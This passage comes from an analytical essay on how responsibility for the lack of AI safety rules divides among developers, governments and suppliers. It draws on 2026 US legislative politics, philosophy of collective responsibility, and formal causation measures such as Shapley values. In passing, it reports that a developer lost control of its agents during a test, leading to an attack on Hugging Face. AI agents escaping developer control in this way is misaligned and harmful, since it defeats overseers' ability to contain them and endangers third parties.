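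The Democrats won both houses in those elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the party will have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives, so the party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. As of early December, Congress had not passed a safety law for the most capable models, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on what one should contain.

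Passing one of these bills might not have prevented much. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. But the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

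The size of the fines also matters. The bill's ordinary penalty is up to $2 million a day. A company earning $500 million a year from a system, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum fine would exceed that revenue. A company earning $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost of doing business. The higher penalty for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, would be much harder to ignore.

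### The case for not acting

The most common argument against domestic rules is competition with China. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race, and opponents of such rules say any restriction would give China the upper hand, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. This is a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a duty to report an incident within 72 hours, which delays nothing. The administration has also made the argument less convincing by approving advanced chip sales to Chinese buyers, since a race too close for safety tests is presumably too close for those sales as well. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026, though none had shipped by then.

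Another worry is that rules would slow innovation, especially at small companies. Cruz has warned of heavy compliance costs for startups and distrusts even testing regimes and guidance documents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lawmakers can address much of this concern by applying rules only to systems above a certain threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

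Rand Paul objected to the kill-switch bill because he thought Congress did not yet understand the technology. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His complaint about the vague definition is fair, but uncertainty about the danger is a reason to collect information, and the incident reports and early access in Warner's bill would have supplied some. Paul did offer a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but John Kennedy, who sponsored the kill-switch bill, rejected the offer because it could cause further delay.

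Officials may also share Aidan Gomez's suspicion that strict rules would help the leading companies stay ahead. Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since an audit that costs the same for everyone burdens small developers more. It is a reason to write the rules without the companies' help, or to pay for audits with a levy on revenue, but not to leave the companies to police themselves, since that gives the incumbents even more freedom.

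Finally, a government can say that voters are entitled to accept a risk, and that they elected a president who opposed regulation. This defence was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In a September 2026 poll that WPXI cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a November exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, although many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

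Together, these reasons justify caution about a licensing system or a long pause, but not the lack of any reporting or testing requirement after July 2026, when it was widely known in Washington that a developer had lost control of its agents during a test.

### How developers contributed to the inaction

The developers who ask for rules have also spent money to influence them. OpenAI's disclosure filings list $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Developers did not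 all share one position, so it would be unfair to hold every developer responsible for the same campaign.

Industry also has cheaper ways to seek influence. Sludge (2026) reports that in late May 2026 an industry-funded institute took congressional staff, including senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, to Austin. Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft law that combined safety audits with limits on state rules. Staff must have written most of the 269-page draft before the trip, so the timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped its contents.

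The best-documented case of lobbying before a policy change is that of the chip maker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues write that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Companies that sell to both sides of a race can make it harder for a government to say that restraint is safe.

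Several developers have changed their positions. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, when Senator Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again among the executives calling for more government oversight. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill, but the company later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then asked for the federal government to have the power to block releases.

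A developer may have good reasons to change its mind. Anthropic moved from disclosure to binding tests after a real change in what models could do. Altman's changes are harder to explain this way, because models were more capable in 2025 than in 2023. Lawmakers who heard both statements could reasonably wonder how far to trust either.

A developer that backs the mildest serious proposal helps to get a law passed, but it may also help to keep stricter terms out. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks in September 2026. Warner told Reuters that much of the bill under discussion concerned reports after an incident, and that he did not want to wait for one.

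### Who answers for a blocked law

Lobbyists can be to blame for a blocked law without lawmakers being any less to blame. A senator who follows a company's bad advice is still responsible for his vote, and the company is responsible for the advice. The company's blame depends on how much it lowered the law's chance of passing and how much harm the law would have prevented.

Suppose the expected harm is 100 without a testing law and 50 with one. The law has a 40% chance of passing, and a developer's campaign cuts this to 20%. Expected harm rises from 80 (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100) to 90 (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100). The campaign accounts for 10 of the 90, or about a ninth. Most of the shortfall in protection existed before the campaign, which supports the view that governments are primarily responsible for the absence of a law.

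A developer that helped defeat a safety rule can't use the rule's absence as an excuse, so it would be sensible to judge the developer as though the rule had passed. If 45 days of outside testing would have revealed a flaw that later caused harm, a developer that campaigned against such testing deserves about as much blame as one that broke a testing law. A rival that supported the law but skipped the test is to blame for skipping it, though not for the lack of a law.

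This standard would be too harsh on someone who opposed a badly written bill in good faith. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and some safety bills deserve to fail. One useful test is whether the opponent proposed another way to reduce the same danger and then worked for it. Cruz said that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". That is a real alternative, but how well it defends him depends on whether he brings it to a vote, and as chair of the committee he has had more power to do so than almost anyone.

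His objection on September 29 probably made little difference by itself because other steps remained. He bears more responsibility for the lack of a committee vote, but shares it with the Republican leaders who control the rest of the timetable and the Democrats who held out for different terms. The main dispute is whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws (a ceiling) or only weaker ones (a floor).

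Suppose Republicans value a ceiling at 3 and a floor at 1, Democrats value a floor at 3 and a ceiling at 1, and both value no law at 0. Both prefer either law to none, but if each insists on its own version, both get 0. Congress then has a coordination failure of its own, and each party is at fault for refusing a compromise it considers better than no law. If Republicans instead value a floor at less than 0, they prefer no law to a floor and should answer for that preference openly.

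These cases will soon be easier to tell apart. Democrats will control the committees from January, and Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of Senate Commerce, has proposed enforceable standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Democrats still disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. If they never agree on a bill, they will no longer be able to blame Cruz for the timetable. If they pass one with Republican help and Trump vetoes it, he and the members who vote to sustain the veto will be mainly responsible for the lack of a law.

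## The view that responsibility is shared, and how shares could be set

Many people think developers, governments and the companies that supply them are all responsible for the lack of an agreement, though not equally. This view fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since some developers campaigned against rules and some members of Congress blocked them. But parties with no common organisation can't act as one, so it is not obvious how they can be responsible for something only a group could have done. It is also unclear how much responsibility each should bear.

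### How strangers can be responsible for not acting together

The philosopher Virginia Held gave the standard example in her 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* One passenger in a subway car attacks another. The other passengers are strangers, and none could stop him alone, but together they easily could. Held argued that we can hold the passengers responsible as a collection if any reasonable person would have seen what they should do.

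In another of Held's cases, strangers need to free an injured man from a collapsed building, but they disagree about how. She thought we may not be able to blame them for failing to use the right method, but we may still blame them for failing to organise themselves to choose one. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid focuses on knowledge, arguing that strangers who never teamed up can deserve blame if they knew what they should be doing together.

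Developers have less excuse than the passengers, because their leaders know one another and have had years to talk. Some joint measures, such as warning each other about a dangerous flaw in software they all use, are as obvious as restraining the attacker. A slowdown is more like the case of the collapsed building, because developers disagree about what to limit and at what level. Here they are at fault for not setting up a body that could decide.

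Critics of Held reply that a crowd of strangers can't deliberate, so it can't have duties. Even if it can have duties, blaming "the industry" doesn't identify what any one developer did wrong. Whether members are responsible for harm that their group failed to prevent is a separate controversy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*.

### The duty to create a body that can act

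In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that a group can have a duty to act only if it has enough structure to be an agent, and that agents can have duties only over things they are able to do. An unorganised crowd therefore has no duties, but its members can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. The AI industry is not an agent, and no single developer can limit the whole industry. But each developer can take steps towards forming a body that could set a limit, so each can have a duty to do so. Once that body exists, it has the duty to act.

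*Group Duties* (Gendreau 2020) reviews a later book in which Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. A collective has shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. Anthropic is a collective in this sense. The leading developers together are at most a coalition, because several say they want a slower pace but the group has no procedure for setting one.

In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins adds a duty to signal that one is willing to coordinate. Suppose each of five developers would accept a common inspector if the other four did. If none of them says so, there will be no inspector, and nobody can tell who was willing. If all five say so publicly, they can appoint one. If only four do, we know which developer to question.

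The duty can also apply before a developer has harmed anyone. In *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, Kahn proposes that those likely to contribute to a structural injustice in future have a precautionary duty to act now. By the same reasoning, a company building its first frontier model should already be helping to create the inspector.

The weakness of Collins's approach is that "taking steps" can mean as little as signing an open letter. It seems better to ask whether a step made the body noticeably more likely to exist or to work, as a binding offer to admit the inspector would.

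### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied a similar problem in the clothing trade. Factory owners could say they were barely solvent and that competitors would undercut them if they paid more. Governments of poor countries could say they had to keep regulation light to attract investment. Young saw some truth in these excuses, but she thought US authorities had no excuse when they failed to enforce labour standards at home.

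Young kept the liability model, which blames people for specific wrongs such as beating workers or breaking labour law, and added a "social connection model". Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular action. Finding one person guilty doesn't clear the others. Following normal business practice is no defence, because the practice itself may be unjust. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott won't change a factory's practices.

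In the 2005 paper, Young named power as one reason why some people owe more than others, but left the full question for later. She died in 2006, and her unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* appeared in 2011. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what we can ask of people depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is how much a party can influence the process, and leading developers and the US government have the most. Privilege matters because a comfortable party can change its habits more easily. A cloud company with many other products can give up some AI revenue, while a start-up with one product may not survive losing it. Interest is a party's stake in change. Young thought victims share responsibility too, so a hospital at risk from AI-assisted attacks should press for safer models. Collective ability is the capacity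 to organise resistance. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have this ability because they work at rival companies and have already acted together once.

Mara Marin (2024) accepts that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but questions whether benefit or influence explains the difference. She points instead to the powers people have because of their place in the structure. An engineer whom a developer can't easily replace has such a power, even if she gains little from the race.

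Young's model fits AI only partly. She designed it for harms to which thousands or millions of people contribute, but AI has only a handful of leading developers. Their decisions leave records, so we can often ask the ordinary questions about fault. The model better fits investors, chip suppliers, business customers and staff, who help sustain the race but don't decide whether to release a system.

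### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that a purely forward-looking duty lets people off too easily. Suppose a developer ought to propose terms for a common inspector this year and does nothing. If we never look back, it has the same duty next year and every year after, and is never to blame. Nussbaum thought people who fail to take up a responsibility are guilty of that failure once the time for acting has passed.

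Young could reply that blaming a developer for creating the race is different from blaming it for ignoring its duty to help end the race. She already accepts that people may be criticized for doing too little, or for doing something that doesn't work. She could extend this criticism to blame for a missed duty and keep most of her model. But the duty would have to be definite, such as proposing terms by the end of the year, because a duty to "work for a safer industry" has no deadline to miss.

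Young also had a practical reason to avoid blame. She thought people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which is easy when others are responsible too. *Pacing the Frontier* gives a little support to both philosophers. It asked for help without demanding that any company stop, and staff at rival developers signed it, as Young might have predicted. But by early December the developers still had no binding agreement, and nobody had to explain why.

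*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related objection that Young's model leads us to play down the culpability of Americans who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. A recorded vote in Congress on an AI bill would be an even clearer case, since we would know how each member voted.

### Dividing the burden

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to divide a burden among parties that contributed differently to the problem and have different means. The 1992 UN climate convention refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Climate ethicists have developed several rules for setting each party's share.

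Under the contribution rule, often called "polluter pays", those who caused more of the problem bear more of the burden. A standard objection to applying it to climate change is that many past emitters are dead, and many didn't know the harm they were doing. This objection is much weaker for AI, because the companies still exist and several of their leaders have warned about the danger.

The benefit rule asks more of those who gained more. It reaches parties that did nothing wrong, which some people think unfair.

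Under the ability rule, those who can do more bear more responsibility. Climate writers usually mean ability to pay, but for AI the ability to prevent harm matters more, because money alone can't stop a release. The drawback is that a careful and capable party may have to make up for a careless one.

The table applies the rules to four parties. The percentages are invented, and only their order within each column matters at first.

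| Party | Contribution | Benefit | Ability to prevent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 60 | 35 | 30 | 42 |
| Its home government | 15 | 20 | 50 | 28 |
| Chip or cloud supplier | 25 | 40 | 15 | 27 |
| State with no developer | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If shares are set by contribution, the developer has the largest because it builds and releases the model. If they are set by benefit, the supplier has the largest because it can sell to every developer in the race and profit whoever wins, while a developer may spend more than it earns for years. If they are set by ability, the home government has the largest because it can bind every developer on its territory.

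Some of these positions could change. The government's figure for contribution is low on the assumption that it merely failed to act, and a government that also obstructs state safety laws deserves a higher one. Formal measures of causal contribution exist, but they depend on disputed tests of what counts as a cause. A state with no developer may also be more powerful than it looks. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading developer, but it controls exports of machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

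If the three rules count equally, the developer bears the largest share, although it comes first on only one of them. Let *w* be the weight on ability, with the rest split equally between contribution and benefit. The developer's share is then 47.5(1 − *w*) + 30*w*, and the government's is 17.5(1 − *w*) + 50*w*. The government bears more than the developer only when *w* is above 0.6. So on figures like these, anyone who puts governments first has to think that ability matters more than contribution and benefit together.

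Percentages make sense for dividing costs, such as an inspector's budget or compensation for victims, but much less sense for dividing tasks. A developer can't pass a law, and a supplier can't test a model it has never seen. It therefore seems best to assign tasks by ability and divide costs by contribution and benefit. The government would require inspections, the developer would admit the inspectors, and the developer and its suppliers would pay most of the bill.

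### What 272 experts thought

Another way to set the shares is to use expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

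The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how much the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in.

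Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received ratings in the same range on most of them. People affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert warned that giving affected people responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". This objection also applies to Young's criterion of interest.

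The study also covered the race itself, under the name "competitive dynamics". The 68 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% on average if companies and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective efforts, the average estimate fell to about 7%. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and such losses are much easier to imagine. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

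The fall from 16.6% to 7% is large compared with most of the other risks. If it is roughly right, failing to take fairly ordinary precautions is a serious omission. But these figures are the beliefs of experts who had no record of accurate forecasting. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part, and everyone answered before the events of 2026.

Expert opinion is good evidence about who has the skills to reduce a risk, and reasonable evidence about whose conduct contributes to it. It is much weaker evidence about who ought to act, because that depends partly on values. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative. They also asked for a single rating, so a 5 might mean that an actor is obliged to act, able to act, or part of the cause. Two actors can therefore have the same median rating for different reasons, and the ratings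 don't show which should act first.

The definition also leaves out who benefits. The experts gave infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power and data, comparatively low ratings for responsibility. This may be partly because nobody asked the experts whether those who profit from a race should help pay to make it safer.

One clear use of the study is that developers and governments can't easily claim after June 2026 that they didn't know informed people expected them to act.

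### When responsibility shared by all is held by none

Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and none acts on it. This is the main objection to sharing responsibility, and a simple model shows how such a sink can arise.

Suppose several developers notice the same flaw in software they all use, and one report to the software's maker would be enough to get it fixed. A developer that reports loses 1, but if nobody reports, each developer loses 2. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that any one developer stays silent, and *n* the number of developers. A developer has no reason to prefer either choice when the loss from reporting equals the loss it expects from staying silent, so 1 = 2*q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With two developers, *q* is 50%, and the chance that nobody reports is 25%. With five, *q* is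 about 84%, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 42%, because each developer relies more on the others.

A rule that names one developer as the reporter, with a penalty of more than 1 for silence, removes the problem. The developers still share an interest in fixing the flaw, but the named one can no longer leave the reporting to the rest.

Sharing responsibility can reduce what each party owes without reducing its blame. If five companies must pay for damage of $100 million, each dollar that one pays is a dollar the others don't. But if two guards both fall asleep on duty, neither is less careless because the other slept too. Similarly, a developer that refuses an inspector is no less at fault when four others also refuse, though it may owe a smaller part of the compensation.

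Problems harder than a software flaw require several parties to act, and some of them may refuse. Each party therefore needs a task it can complete whatever the others do. For example, a party can publish, by March 1, the terms on which it would accept inspection, but it cannot reach an agreement alone. A neutral body, or at least the public, must be able to check whether each party completed its task, and a party that misses its deadline must face consequences.

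The duties also need an order. For example, the home government might have to convene talks by June. If it didn't, the developers would have to set up an interim inspector themselves, as far as competition law allows. One expert in the Delphi study suggested a body that would suit this role, a mutual insurance company owned by the developers it insures, which would police its members and set minimum standards. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would help to pay for their accidents. The government would still be to blame for missing its deadline, because otherwise any party could escape a duty by waiting for it to pass to the next.

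No one has the authority to impose such a list on every developer and state, so the parties may argue about their places on it. They can reduce such disputes by accepting a provisional order and settling the final division of costs later. In Collins's terms, agreeing to an order would be a step towards forming a body that can act.

The parties at the top of the list may fail together, which is a harder problem. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. A chip supplier would be a poor party to fall back on, because it profits from that competition. States with no developer come last in the table above, but they have a strong interest in safety and less money at stake. If the developers and their home government missed their deadlines, those states could refuse to let uninspected models into their markets. A large market such as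 the European Union could do this alone, while smaller states would probably have to act together.

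## Causation when no single party's choice was decisive

It is hard to divide responsibility by contribution when several parties did wrong at once, because each may be able to say truthfully that the harm would have happened even if it had acted properly. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several tests for such cases, and the choice of test can shift most of the responsibility from one party to another.

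### One government and three developers

Developers A, B and C are all racing, government G does nothing, and the race leads to an accident. G could have prevented it by ordering the developers to hold back. The developers could also have prevented it, but only if all three had held back. Assume for now that everyone knew this.

Under the *but-for test*, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. G's inaction passes the test because an order would have prevented the accident. A's racing fails it because B and C would still have raced, and B's and C's racing fails for the same reason. So on this test, G's inaction caused the accident, but no individual company's racing did.

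In a standard counterexample to the but-for test, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither was necessary for the fire, and neither counts as a cause under the test. Yet hardly anyone would deny that the arsonist caused the fire.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, the *NESS test*, in a 1985 article. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts the proposal, which built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, trace the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill.

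To apply the test to A, we look for a set of things that really happened and together guaranteed the accident. "G does nothing and A races" is such a set. If we remove A's racing, G's inaction alone doesn't guarantee an accident, since all three developers might have held back. So A is a cause. If we remove G's inaction, A's racing alone doesn't guarantee an accident, since G might have stopped it. So G is also a cause. The same reasoning works for B and C, so all four parties are causes.

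G's inaction can count as a cause. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a result because a process that would have prevented that result fails. Here, that process is the order G never gave.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, and that no critic had undermined its central argument. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claims that academics now generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it, though he is not a neutral judge of his own test. But the test only distinguishes causes from non-causes, so it gives no reason to treat G, which could have prevented the accident on its own, differently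 from A, which could not.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first appeared in 2003) defines a party's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the party's own choice became decisive. The degree is 0 if the party's choice was not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more switch changes the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each person who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result.

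G's choice was already decisive, so its *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. A's choice would have been decisive only if B and C had both held back, so its *k* is 2 and its degree is 1/3. B and C each get 1/3 as well. The four degrees add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill.

The parties' *Shapley values* do add up to 1. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this measure in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. If the four parties correct their conduct one at a time, in any order, one party's correction will finally prevent the accident. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which its correction does this.

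Four parties can take their turns in 24 orders. G is decisive unless it comes last, after all three developers. It comes last in 6 orders, so it is decisive in the other 18, and its value is 18/24, or 3/4. In the 6 orders where G comes last, the developer in third place is decisive. Each developer is third in 2 of them, so each has a value of 2/24, or 1/12.

Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value as a possible way to refine their measure of responsibility. They point out that a winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, though a voter in the larger election may feel that responsibility is more spread out. If we take the losing votes as fixed, the Shapley value is 1 for the lone voter and 1/100 for each of the hundred winning voters.

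### A second government

Now put C in another country, under government H. G can give orders only to A and B, and H can give orders only to C. Preventing the accident requires restraint in both countries:

(G acts, or A and B hold back) **and** (H acts, or C holds back)

As before, all the developers race and both governments do nothing.

None of the five parties passes the but-for test, because correcting its own conduct alone would have made no difference. If G had acted, C would still have raced, and if C had held back, A and B would still have raced. All five pass the NESS test, because G's inaction combined with A's or B's racing was enough for an accident, as was H's inaction combined with C's racing.

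To find the degrees, we count how many other choices would have to change.

- G becomes decisive once C's country is safe, which takes one change (H acts or C holds back). Its degree is 1/2.
- H and C each become decisive once the other country is safe, which also takes one change (G acts). Their degrees are 1/2.
- A becomes decisive only if B holds back and C's country is safe. That takes two changes, so A's degree is 1/3, and so is B's.

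For the Shapley values, there are 120 possible orders of five parties. G is decisive if C's country is already safe when its turn comes but A and B have not both gone. The parties that went before G could then be:

- H alone or C alone (2 possibilities with 6 orders each, or 12 orders);
- H and C together, or one of them with one of A and B (5 possibilities with 4 orders each, or 20 orders);
- H and C together with one of A and B (2 possibilities with 6 orders each, or 12 orders).

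That makes 44 orders out of 120, or 11/30.

H is decisive if the other country is already safe and C has not yet gone. The parties before H are G alone (6 orders), any two of G, A and B (12 orders), or all three (6 orders). H is therefore decisive in 24 of the 120 orders, or 1/5, and C has the same value. A is decisive if B has gone, G has not, and C's country is already safe. The parties before A are B and either H or C (8 orders), or all three (6 orders). A is therefore decisive in 14 orders, or 7/60, and B has the same value. The counts for all five parties add up to 120.

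| Party | Degree, one government | Shapley value, one government | Degree, two governments | Shapley value, two governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 11/30 |
| H | – | – | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/60 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/60 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

C did the same thing in both cases, but its Shapley value more than doubles when it is under a different government. As the only developer in its country, it could have made that country safe alone, while A and B needed each other. G has a larger value than H because two developers would have had to hold back to make up for G's inaction, and only one to make up for H's.

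On the Shapley measure, a single government has 75% of the responsibility and the developers together have 25%. If there are two governments, their combined share is 17/30, or about 57%, and the developers' share rises to about 43%. So the view that governments are primarily responsible is weaker when authority over the industry is divided between states, as it is in AI.

### How the description decides the answer

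All these figures depend on whose choices we include. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* separates a model's background conditions from its possible causes. People investigating a forest fire, for example, usually treat the oxygen in the air as a background condition.

We could take G's inaction for granted in the same way, perhaps because nobody expected this government to regulate anything. Only the three developers then remain, and each has a degree and a Shapley value of 1/3. If we instead take the racing for granted, on the theory that companies always race, G is the only cause and has a value of 1 on both measures. The accident is the same each time, so a developer who blames the government and a minister who blames the industry may agree on every fact and disagree only about which conduct was to be expected.

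The shares also depend on how finely each company is divided into parties. Suppose that in the one-government case, C could hold back only if both its board and its chief executive agreed, and we count them separately, making five parties in all. G's Shapley value rises to 4/5, and A and B fall to 1/20 each. C's board and chief executive also have 1/20 each, so C's total is 1/10, twice A's, only because we split C and not A. Anyone using these measures to divide a bill should describe all the companies in the same detail. Otherwise, the companies will have a reason to dispute how they were split.

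The example also treats the accident as a product of the race as a whole, but harm often comes through one model. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we record only who threw, both are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is not a cause. Suzy's degree then rises to 1 if we consider situations in which Billy misses, but stays at 1/2 if we exclude them because he never misses.

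Suppose criminals attack a hospital with developer A's model, but would have used developer B's a week later if A's had been unavailable. A contributed to the attack because the criminals used its model. B may have been just as careless, but it contributed to this attack only if its own rush to release pushed A to release early. An investigator would need evidence of that pressure, such as internal messages showing that A cut short its testing because of B's launch date.

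The NESS test has the opposite problem of counting too many people as causes. In the Queen of England problem, which Braham and van Hees discuss, your neighbour promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if the Queen had watered it, so her omission seems to be a cause too. Braham and van Hees accept that we have to choose whose conduct to examine before we apply the test, and say that we must justify the choice. For an AI accident, the obvious justification is that someone had a duty to act, so we have to settle at least part of the argument about duties before we can say who caused what.

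They also point out that the NESS test gives the wrong result when we apply it to conditional plans. One assassin poisons a man in the morning. A second planned to shoot him in the afternoon only if the poison failed, and so never fires. If we treat the plan as the second assassin's conduct, the test counts it as a cause of the man's death, because the plan guaranteed that he would die. Several developers have published conditional policies, such as holding back only if rivals do. An investigator should therefore apply the test to what a developer did, not to what its policy would have allowed in other circumstances.

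Finally, the measures above treat all developers as equal. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each party a weight. A party's degree of responsibility is then its weight divided by the combined weight of that party and the others that would have to change. If A is twice as large as B or C in the one-government case, A's degree is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 1/2, and B and C have 1/4 each. But "large" could refer to computing power, spending or number of users, and each developer will prefer the one that makes it look small.

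### Knowledge, fault and the cost of acting

Chockler and Halpern say that their measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they write, but to judge whether he acted wrongly we must also ask what else he could have done. G's degree of responsibility is 1 whether it ignored ten warnings or received none, and A's is 1/3 whether holding back would have delayed it by a week or destroyed the company.

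Braham and van Hees argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they chose freely, their conduct was a cause under the NESS test, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. To make the last condition precise, they define the *avoidance potential* of a choice. This is the number of situations, among those that could arise given what the other parties want, in which the choice would not make the person a cause of the outcome. Someone who caused a harm is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the one they chose.

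Suppose in the one-government case the others were certain to act as they did, so that A faced only one situation. If A races, it is a cause of the accident, so racing has an avoidance potential of 0. If A holds back, the accident still happens, but A is no longer a cause, so holding back has an avoidance potential of 1. A is therefore responsible, provided it was reasonable to ask A to hold back. The same is true of B and C, and G is responsible by a similar calculation if it could reasonably have given the order.

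On this account, A can be responsible even though it could not have prevented the accident alone. Braham and van Hees give the example of two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first is responsible even if the second was certain to fire, because the first could have avoided being one of the killers. This answers the excuse that a rival would have done it anyway, at least when assigning blame for past harm. A separate question is whether a victim of the accident should receive less money because she would have been "no worse off" without A's conduct. Wright treats this as a possible limit on liability.

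Much then depends on what counts as reasonable. A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint is not responsible if the thief uses it to rob a bank. In Braham and van Hees's example of an overgrazed pasture, we can't ask a farmer to keep every cow at home if his family would starve, but we can ask him to send fewer. Likewise, a small developer with one product might have a good excuse for not stopping altogether, but not for skipping a two-day test. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what counts as reasonable, so people who disagree about how much a company should sacrifice will still disagree about who is responsible.

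They also assume that everyone knows which outcome follows from each combination of choices, which is far from true in AI. Beckers compares their definition with others and adds the condition that the party was aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a *degree of blame*, which is a party's average degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

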